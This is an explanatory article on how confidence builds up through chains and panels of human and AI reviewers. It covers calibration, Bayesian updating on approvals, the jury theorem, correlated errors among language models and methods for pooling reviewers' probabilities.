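# How Confidence Propagates Through Chains of Human and Model Reviewers

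## Review chains, and what confidence means in them

A review chain is a sequence of people or AI models in which each one checks, edits or approves what the previous one passed on. Editors, auditors and programmers have long worked this way, but language models, AI systems that generate text and program code, now do much of the writing and much of the checking. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges and several agents review each change, as the company's deputy security chief Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

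Each approval makes the result look more certain. It may or may not make the result more likely to be right.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether the travel budget policy allows a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor. The system searches the policy documents and finds passages on thresholds for employees, but little about contractors. It records the gap, then either searches again or goes ahead. A language model drafts an answer, and a verifier (assumed here to be a second language model) scores it. Depending on the score, the system either returns the answer directly or holds it for a human reviewer, who approves it or sends it back.

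Suppose the verifier and the reviewer both approve, so the employee receives an answer that three parties support. The joint confidence of the chain is the probability that it states or implies that the answer is right. How high this should be depends on what information each party had. If the search never found the contractor rule, the drafter worked without it. A verifier that reads only the draft and the same retrieved passages also lacks the rule, so its approval can't make up for the omission.

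### Chain, panel and discussion

The assistant is a chain because work moves through it in one direction. A handoff is a point where one party's output becomes the next party's input. The company could arrange the same reviewers differently. In a panel, three verifiers would judge the draft without seeing each other's verdicts, and the system would combine the results, perhaps by majority vote. In a discussion, the verifiers would read each other's verdicts and could then revise their own.

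*UMAS* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty in multi-model systems, represents such a system as a graph with one node for each agent in each round of communication and an arrow wherever one agent's output feeds into another's. In this kind of graph, a chain is a single line of arrows. A panel has an arrow from each reviewer to the point where their verdicts are combined, and no arrows between reviewers. In a discussion, arrows run from each first-round verdict to the other reviewers in the second round.

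These arrows matter because an approval from someone who has already read another approval may add little to it. But two reviewers who never communicate can still have learned the same mistake, so the absence of an arrow doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. Anthropic's code review puts a panel inside a chain. Several agents with narrow, separate briefs examine a change, and people approve the most critical code. Clinton says one advantage of this design is that the agents "do not share biases and blindspots". That may be so, but the article doesn't report how often two agents miss the same flaw, which is the evidence needed to judge the claim.

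### The forms confidence takes

The most explicit form of confidence is a percentage that the model writes when prompted for one, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Its reliability varies considerably by task. On the research questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of about 98, but got about 82% of them right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four question types in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions.

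A second measure comes from inside the model. A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer *y* to a question *x* gives

P(*y* | *x*) = ∏ p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍earlier tokens₎).

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. This score measures how likely the model is to produce the text, not how likely the text is to be true. It also depends on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered. If a pipeline passes on this score without its context,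 the next component can't interpret it.

One way to estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals is to run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which compared several reasoning paths of one model, error rates were generally below 15% when all the paths agreed and typically between 40% and 70% when agreement was low. But a model can also repeat a misconception consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers per question and found that all three matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. So unanimous errors happen, but these samples are too small to estimate how often. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) instead measures agreement across separately trained models, using the share of the panel that gave the most common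 answer as a confidence score to decide when the system should abstain.

People show something similar. In the experiments that Koriat (2012) reviews, participants were more confident in a choice when more of the others had made it, even though nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. Their confidence did not track whether the choice was correct.

Reviewers often pass on only an approval, without a number. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that accepts a code change automatically only if a model reviewer gives it a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and places every part of it in a safe category, among other checks. An 8 and a 10 both come out as "accept". RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes this way. An approval implies a probability, the share of approved items that turn out to be sound, but estimating it requires a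 record of outcomes. Engineers later reverse RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, but RADAR selects low-risk changes in the first place, so that ratio reflects both the reviewer's skill and how easy the changes were to review.

The last kind of confidence is the impression a text leaves on its reader, which in many chains is the only kind the final human has. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now, so the sizes of the effects may have changed, but readers probably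 still react to length in the same way.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. With good calibration, about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

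The table follows ten drafts from the policy assistant, seven right and three wrong, with confidence scores from three imaginary verifiers.

| Drafts | Outcome | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| 6–7 | right | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Average confidence | 70% right | 70% | 96% | 70% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
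| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Verifier A is perfectly calibrated but can't help decide which drafts to send to a person. Verifier B ranks every right draft above every wrong one, but anyone who treats its 90% as the real chance that a draft is right will approve three bad answers. Verifier C is calibrated and separates right drafts from wrong ones fairly well.

The Brier score in the bottom row is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome,

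BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. It rewards calibration and discrimination together, so C wins easily, while B's overconfidence costs it more than its perfect ranking earns.

Verifier B has a real counterpart. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and asked for its chances of resolving them. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the observed rate was 10.3%. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.092 that a forecaster would have got by putting 10.3% on every conjecture. Even so, the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so its ranking was somewhat informative.

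Of the two faults, poor calibration is easier to repair. Given enough past outcomes, an engineer can learn that B's 98 means "right" and its 90 means "wrong", and relabel the scores, but no relabeling can recover a ranking from A's row of 70s. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) rates AUROC, a measure of discrimination, as less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems fair for a user reading a single answer, but it undervalues discrimination in a review chain, where a verifier's main job is to pick out the drafts that need a second look. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that pairing a human with a less accurate model that has better discrimination can produce more accurate joint decisions, at least if the human is well calibrated. Pipeline builders will mostly have to measure both properties themselves.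 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When agreement inflates confidence

Agreement inflates confidence when joint confidence rises by more than accuracy does, that is, when c₁ − c₀ > a₁ − a₀. Here a₀ and c₀ are accuracy and confidence before a review, and a₁ and c₁ are the same quantities among the answers that pass it.

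Suppose the policy assistant produces 100 drafts with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right. The verifier approves 76 of the right drafts, and the system shows the employee 95% confidence in every approved answer, regardless of how many flawed drafts were also approved. Whether that figure is accurate depends on the verifier's false approval rate, the share of flawed drafts it approves. If it approves 4 of the 20 flawed drafts, 76 of the 80 approved answers are right, so accuracy is also 95%. If it approves 14, 76 of 90 are right, or about 84%, so the review has raised accuracy by about 4 points but confidence by 15. If it approves 19, 76 of 95 are right, so accuracy is still 80% and only confidence has risen.

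The definition concerns a change, so the starting level also matters. If a drafter is as underconfident as Claude Opus 4.6 was on ConfidenceBench, a review could raise its confidence more than its accuracy and thereby improve its calibration.

Pairs of people can become more confident when they agree, whether or not agreement makes them more likely to be right. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, had 16 pairs look for a faint target in one of two brief displays. Each person privately chose a display and placed a wager, then the pair discussed the trial and placed a joint wager. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 70% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, both partners are right on 49% of trials and both wrong on 9%, so a pair that agrees should be right about 84% of the time.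 Pairs were more accurate when they agreed, so their larger joint wagers made sense. However, 50 trials, which the participants could not identify, had no target. People wagered less on these trials overall, so they registered the missing signal, but the gap in wagers between agreement and disagreement was just as large as on the real trials. The pairs were following a habit that is sensible when there is a target, but agreement carried no information on these trials.

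People's confidence can rise with AI assistance while their accuracy falls. In the news-labeling study *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people's confidence on a seven-point scale rose by 0.46 after reliable AI labels and by 0.45 after misleading ones. The share of people's own labels that matched the reference fell from 26% to 18% when the AI's label diverged completely from it.

Accuracy and confidence can also change at different steps. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer and then to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore made people more confident without improving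 their decisions. Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown accuracy and confidence rising together. In the same team's study of law-school logic questions, however, explanations written by a model did raise accuracy.

Three causes account for much of the unearned confidence in chains and panels. First, reviewers share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. Second, uncertainty is lost at handoffs. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to interfaces that pass on fluent text or finished actions without the uncertainty behind them. Third, reviewers influence each other. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) found that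 people became more overconfident after interacting with other decision makers, most plausibly because explaining a choice to someone else means building a case for it.

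## How much agreement should raise confidence

### What one approval is worth

An approval is evidence that work is sound only to the extent that sound work gets approved more often than flawed work. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest here in terms of odds. The odds that an item is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. After an approval,

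new odds = old odds × P(approve | sound) / P(approve | flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the item is". Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Its denominator is the reviewer's false approval rate.

Suppose 80% of items are sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so one approval raises the odds that an item is sound from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92.3%. If a second reviewer with the same record also approves, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, the odds triple again to 36:1, or 97.3%.

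Tripling the odds a second time assumes conditional independence: given that an item is sound, or given that it is flawed, one reviewer's verdict says nothing more about the other's. Without that assumption, the rates that matter for the second reviewer are its rates on items that the first has already approved. If it approves 95% of the sound items in that group and 80% of the flawed ones, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.19, and two approvals give 93.4%. With 1,000 items, the counts are:

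| | Sound | Flawed | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| First reviewer approves | 720 | 60 | 92.3% |
| Both approve, independent | 648 | 18 | 97.3% |
| Both approve, dependent | 684 | 48 | 93.4% |

The second reviewer's overall record wouldn't reveal the problem. If it also approves 36 of the 80 sound items that the first rejected, and 12 of the 140 flawed ones, its totals are 720 sound items and 60 flawed ones, the same as the first reviewer's. Testing the two separately would therefore suggest that their agreement justifies 97.3% confidence. Finding the right figure requires giving both reviewers the same flawed items and counting how many they both approve.

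Rejections should also change confidence. In this example a reviewer rejects 10% of sound items and 70% of flawed ones, so a rejection divides the odds by 7. One approval and one rejection from independent reviewers leave the odds at about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, which is lower than before review. A pipeline that sends unchanged work to new reviewers until one approves, and then reports only the approval, discards the evidence from the rejections.

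### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a panel is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right one. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 97% of the time with 21. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of three voters is right only 35% of the time.

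These figures are averages over a panel's majority verdicts, and an individual verdict can deserve much more or less confidence. Suppose half the items are sound, and reviewers are right 70% of the time on sound and flawed items alike. Each vote then multiplies or divides the odds that an item is sound by 7/3, so opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters. A 6–5 verdict from eleven reviewers deserves 70% confidence, the same as a single reviewer's verdict, while an 11–0 verdict deserves more than 99.9%. Using the panel's average accuracy of 92% for both would greatly overstate confidence in the 6–5 verdict.

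The condition that voters are equally competent also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), point out that larger groups can do worse if the new members are less competent. For instance, if two independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, a simple majority vote lowers accuracy from 90% to 79%. Average competence alone doesn't determine a group's accuracy either. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example based on a theorem by Hoeffding in which the best possible three-person jury with an average competence of 70% has two members who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time, so their majority is always right.

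Independence is harder to achieve. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but their votes can still have common causes, such as the same misleading witness or, in the policy assistant example, the same incomplete passages.

A natural repair is to consider items with the same common causes together, since their remaining errors may well be independent. But then the competence condition tends to fail, because reviewers who are right most of the time overall may be wrong most of the time when the shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Their alternative theorem lets competence vary with the circumstances, provided that it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Majorities in larger groups of reviewers are still more accurate, but their accuracy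 now approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

In the table below, every reviewer is right 70% of the time on average. In the second column, reviewers err independently on all items. In the third, five in six items are easy and one in six is misleading. Each reviewer is right on 80% of the easy items but only 20% of the misleading ones, so reviewers' errors are correlated. This kind of correlation is called shared difficulty, and it arises because some items are hard for everyone.

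| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 83.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 83.3% |

With three reviewers, the two cases are hard to tell apart, so a pilot with a small panel could easily miss the problem. With 21, the majority is right on nearly all the easy items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, and adding more reviewers can't change that.

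A panel of dependent reviewers can still be useful, and some kinds of dependence make it more accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes a 1992 result by Ladha that gives conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still beats the average voter. Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups, where one group tends to be right when the other is wrong, can raise the majority's accuracy. In the earlier example, if the second reviewer approved 90% of the sound items that the first had passed but only 10% of the flawed ones, two approvals would give 99.1% confidence, more than two independent approvals would. So it may be better to choose a second reviewer for its ability to catch what the first misses than for its overall accuracy.

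### The effective number of reviewers

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the value of a larger panel. Suppose *k* reviewers each score an item, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average score is

(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average of *n* independent reviewers would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers, the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise:

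*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, which no panel with that correlation can exceed.

| Actual reviewers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
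| Ceiling | none | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers provide two-thirds of the precision that any number of them could. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits in general, and especially for sources whose errors are jointly normal (bell-shaped). They found the upper bounds on precision to be "remarkably low", and the value of each additional source can fall quickly.

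Researchers now apply the formula to model judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, so together they are worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two.

The correlation between reviewers' verdicts has to be calculated separately for sound and flawed items, since two reviewers can often agree simply because both are good at the job. The independent reviewers in the opening example give the same verdict on 77% of items. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.34 across all 1,000 items, but the correlation is zero within the sound items and within the flawed items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this problem in real data on repeated judgments.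 When it pooled correct and incorrect items, two reasoning models appeared to have much more correlated verdicts than the others. The difference disappeared when it calculated the correlation separately for each group.

Even with the right correlation, the effective number measures the precision of an average. It doesn't by itself give the probability that a unanimous verdict is right. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes, Kaniovski (2010) pointed out that panels with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Three ways in which 21 reviewers might come to share errors illustrate how large the difference can be:

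- **Shared difficulty:** five items in six are easy and one is misleading, as before.
- **Common source:** on 24% of items, all the reviewers take their verdict from one source, which is right 70% of the time. On the rest they judge independently.
- **Opinion leader:** on every item, each reviewer has a separate 49% chance of copying a leader who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise judges independently.

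In all three cases, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the correlation between any two is 0.24, and the effective number of reviewers is 3.6. We again assume that half the items are sound and that reviewers are equally accurate on sound and flawed ones.

| How errors arise | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 83% | 83% |
| Common source | 91% | 70% |
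| Opinion leader | 73% | 99.9% |

When 21 reviewers share a common source, they almost never all agree unless they all repeat it, so their unanimous verdict is only as reliable as the source. When some reviewers follow an opinion leader, a unanimous mistake almost never happens, because everyone who ignored the leader would have to make the same error independently. Someone who treated the panel as 3.6 independent reviewers in agreement would state about 96% confidence, which is wrong in every row of the table. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariances and correlations so that researchers can carry results from one framework to the other, but inferring confidence from a correlation still requires an assumption about what produced the correlation.

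### Pooling stated confidence

When reviewers report a probability instead of a yes or no, a system can combine the numbers directly. One method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so if two reviewers give the same answer with confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂, and their evidence is independent, the joint confidence is

*c* = *c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)).

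Two confidences of 0.8 each correspond to odds of 4 to 1. Together they make 16 to 1, or 0.94.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) adds a discount *w*, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the combined log-odds. With *w* = 1, the evidence counts in full. With *w* = 0.5, two confidences of 0.8 give a joint confidence of 0.8, which is correct if the second reviewer only repeats the first. When the two models disagree, the method takes the more confident model's answer and multiplies the difference between the log-odds by *w*.

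Their experiment used 14 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, arranged in 30 pairs, six on each of five benchmarks. One benchmark covered college-level science, one yes-or-no reading questions, one hate speech, and two the stance a text takes on a topic. Each model answered alone, then read the other's reasoning and could revise its answer. The system kept a revised answer only if the model's confidence had risen by more than a learned amount, then pooled the two models' resulting confidences. The team tried both token probabilities and verbalized confidence, and calibrated each model's scores beforehand on separate validation questions.

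Pooling calibrated scores produced overconfident results. The discount that worked best on the validation data was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two confidences of 0.8 give about 0.86. For the main method, the discount reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with verbalized confidence. It barely changed the ranking of answers, since multiplying every log-odds by the same positive number keeps them in order.

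The result is good evidence that a single fitted number can correct much of the error from overcounting. But the pooled scores were not the best calibrated. With token probabilities, one debating model's own calibrated confidence had an average error of about 0.03, lower than the discounted score's on every benchmark. The discounted score did better on Brier score on four of the five benchmarks because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. The models were also small by current standards, and the best discount for a pair of frontier models could well be different.

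*w* also reflects more than how much two reviewers share. Elahi and colleagues attribute the dependence mainly to the models' interaction, but models can also share errors before they interact, and the discount corrects for both. It can also compensate for counting the base rate twice. In the opening example, each reviewer's approval alone justifies 92.3% confidence, and the formula combines two such confidences into 99.3% instead of 97.3%. Each 92.3% already includes the fact that 80% of items are sound, so the formula counts that fact twice. Dividing the combined odds by the base odds of 4 to 1 fixes this without any discount.

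The correlation determines the right discount in one simple case, where the evidence behind each reviewer's confidence is normally distributed, every pair of reviewers has the same correlation *r*, and the two answers start out equally likely. The discount is then 1/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), and the pooled log-odds are the average log-odds multiplied by the effective number of reviewers. For two reviewers, a discount of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 in their evidence.

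### When an average is too cautious

Many systems average the reviewers' probabilities to avoid overcounting, but averaging can undercount independent evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a group of forecasters who all give an event a 60% chance but rely on different information. Someone with all of their information could be much more confident. If five of them had independent evidence and had each started from even odds, combining their evidence would give a probability of 88%, while averaging their forecasts would still give 60%.

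An average of forecasts can be too cautious even if each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Someone who has seen only part of the evidence is right to stay closer to 50%, but that caution is no longer warranted once the group has pooled its evidence. Baron and colleagues also identify a purely numerical reason why averages are too cautious. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can err upward by at most 10 points but downward by as much as 90, so random errors tend to pull the average toward the middle. Using the median avoids this numerical problem, but it doesn't correct for the caution of forecasters who have each seen only part of the evidence.

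The remedy is to "extremize" the average, that is, to push it toward 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues use

*t*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds of *p* by *a*. They tested it on forecasts of international events from a tournament in which nearly 2,000 people took part, using 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best value of *a* for the average was 2.43, which turns 70% into about 89%. It lowered the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, the best value was 3.08, and the score fell from 0.196 to 0.139. This fits the explanation, since people who know they are missing more information should hold back more. The medians needed less correction, 1.78 and 2.34. The team chose these values to fit the same questions on which it reported the scores, so the gains on new questions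 would probably be somewhat smaller.

Other work supports the basic idea. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a formula with one adjustable parameter that outperformed several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal because it doesn't behave as if it pooled the forecasters' information.

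Extremizing and discounting adjust the same quantity from different starting points. Extremizing scales up the average of the reviewers' log-odds, and discounting scales down their sum. Suppose two reviewers each have a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying their average log-odds by 1 gives 0.8, which is right if they have the same evidence, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.94, which is right if their evidence is independent. Elahi and colleagues found that the sum was too high and that the median discount was 0.65, which for two reviewers is the same as multiplying the average by 1.3. A team that started from the average would have called that adjustment extremizing.

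The right multiplier can also be below 1. Baron and colleagues report finding such cases in later research, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. A pipeline therefore shouldn't use a multiplier taken from geopolitical forecasting, where hundreds of people may each have read different news. Three verifiers that read the same draft and the same passages have little separate information to combine. If one checks the policy text, another checks the contractor's agreement and a third looks up past decisions, their agreement justifies more confidence than the average of their individual estimates.

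Combining several runs of one model on the same material mostly reduces random variation. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Less noise can make a confidence score more stable and accurate, but it gives no reason to push the score toward certainty.

### Agreement among many possible answers

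Agreement is also weaker evidence when two reviewers could easily agree by mistake. If the only choices are "approve" and "reject", two reviewers who are both wrong about an item must agree. If they have to supply a number, a name or a line of code, two wrong reviewers will often give different answers.

Let each of two reviewers be right with probability *c*, independently, and let *s* be the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

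*c*² / (*c*² + *s*(1 − *c*)²).

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong reviewers must give the same answer, so *s* = 1, and two reviewers with 80% accuracy are right in 94% of their agreements. On a four-option question whose wrong answers are equally tempting, *s* is one third, and the figure rises to 98%. The effect is larger for weak reviewers. Two with 40% accuracy are right in 31% of their agreements on the yes-or-no question and 57% on the four-option question. Elahi and colleagues also use the yes-or-no formula on questions with three or four options. This understates the value of agreement on those questions, which partly offsets the overcounting that their discount corrects.

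This is a reason to have a second model work out the answer itself, when the task allows it, and compare the two results. A matching figure for the contractor's spending limit is stronger evidence than an approval of the first model's figure, if the second model hasn't seen that figure. But the advantage depends on the models giving different answers when they are wrong, and an outdated policy document would lead both to the same wrong limit. With *s* = 0.87, the overlap in wrong answers in the Colombian law study, two agreeing reviewers with 80% accuracy are right about 95% of the time, barely more than the 94% for a yes-or-no question. Even that assumes that their errors are independent.

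## How often different models make the same mistake

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs and chooses the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs.

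Each version was very reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

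Eckhardt and Lee gave the standard explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Two programmers who work in complete isolation both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is the increase caused by some inputs being harder than others. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 0.01% of them. If all the failures fall on 2% of inputs, where each version fails half the time, they fail together on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often. Littlewood and Miller extended the argument to versions written by different methods. The variance then becomes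 a covariance between how hard inputs are for each method, which can be small or even negative.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry test. Of those, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more of the rest failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. There were 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

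Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and it was easy to outvote. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, probably because two members shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third.

The same logic applies when a machine-learning system averages several models' predictions. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the models' predictions minus their mean squared distance from the average. If the right number is 10, predictions of 8 and 12 average to 10, while averaging two predictions of 12 is no better than using one.

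### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 language models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If chosen at random |
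|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, nearly every pair gave the same answer more often than expected by chance. The oddest case was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the team knew of no public statement that they were related. A customer using both as reviewers could have been paying twice for what was practically one reviewer.

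Models can easily exceed the random rate, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models also tend to prefer certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. One of its comparisons between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model was not statistically significant, with only 12 shared wrong answers. But the models were highly confident in their shared errors, so a pipeline that discards low-confidence answers would have kept most of them.

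Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models make the same mistakes most often. On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of identical errors, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 13. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8 and higher accuracy about 5. So a company that uses the two best models from different vendors may be choosing a pair with unusually similar mistakes.

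Those models are now old, but newer ones also make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. By the effective-number formula, a correlation of 0.46 limits a panel of any size to the precision of about 2.2 independent reviewers. Chen also tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, about 2.5 times as many as their pairwise correlations implied. The count is small, but it illustrates again that you can't tell from pairwise correlations how often a whole panel will be wrong.

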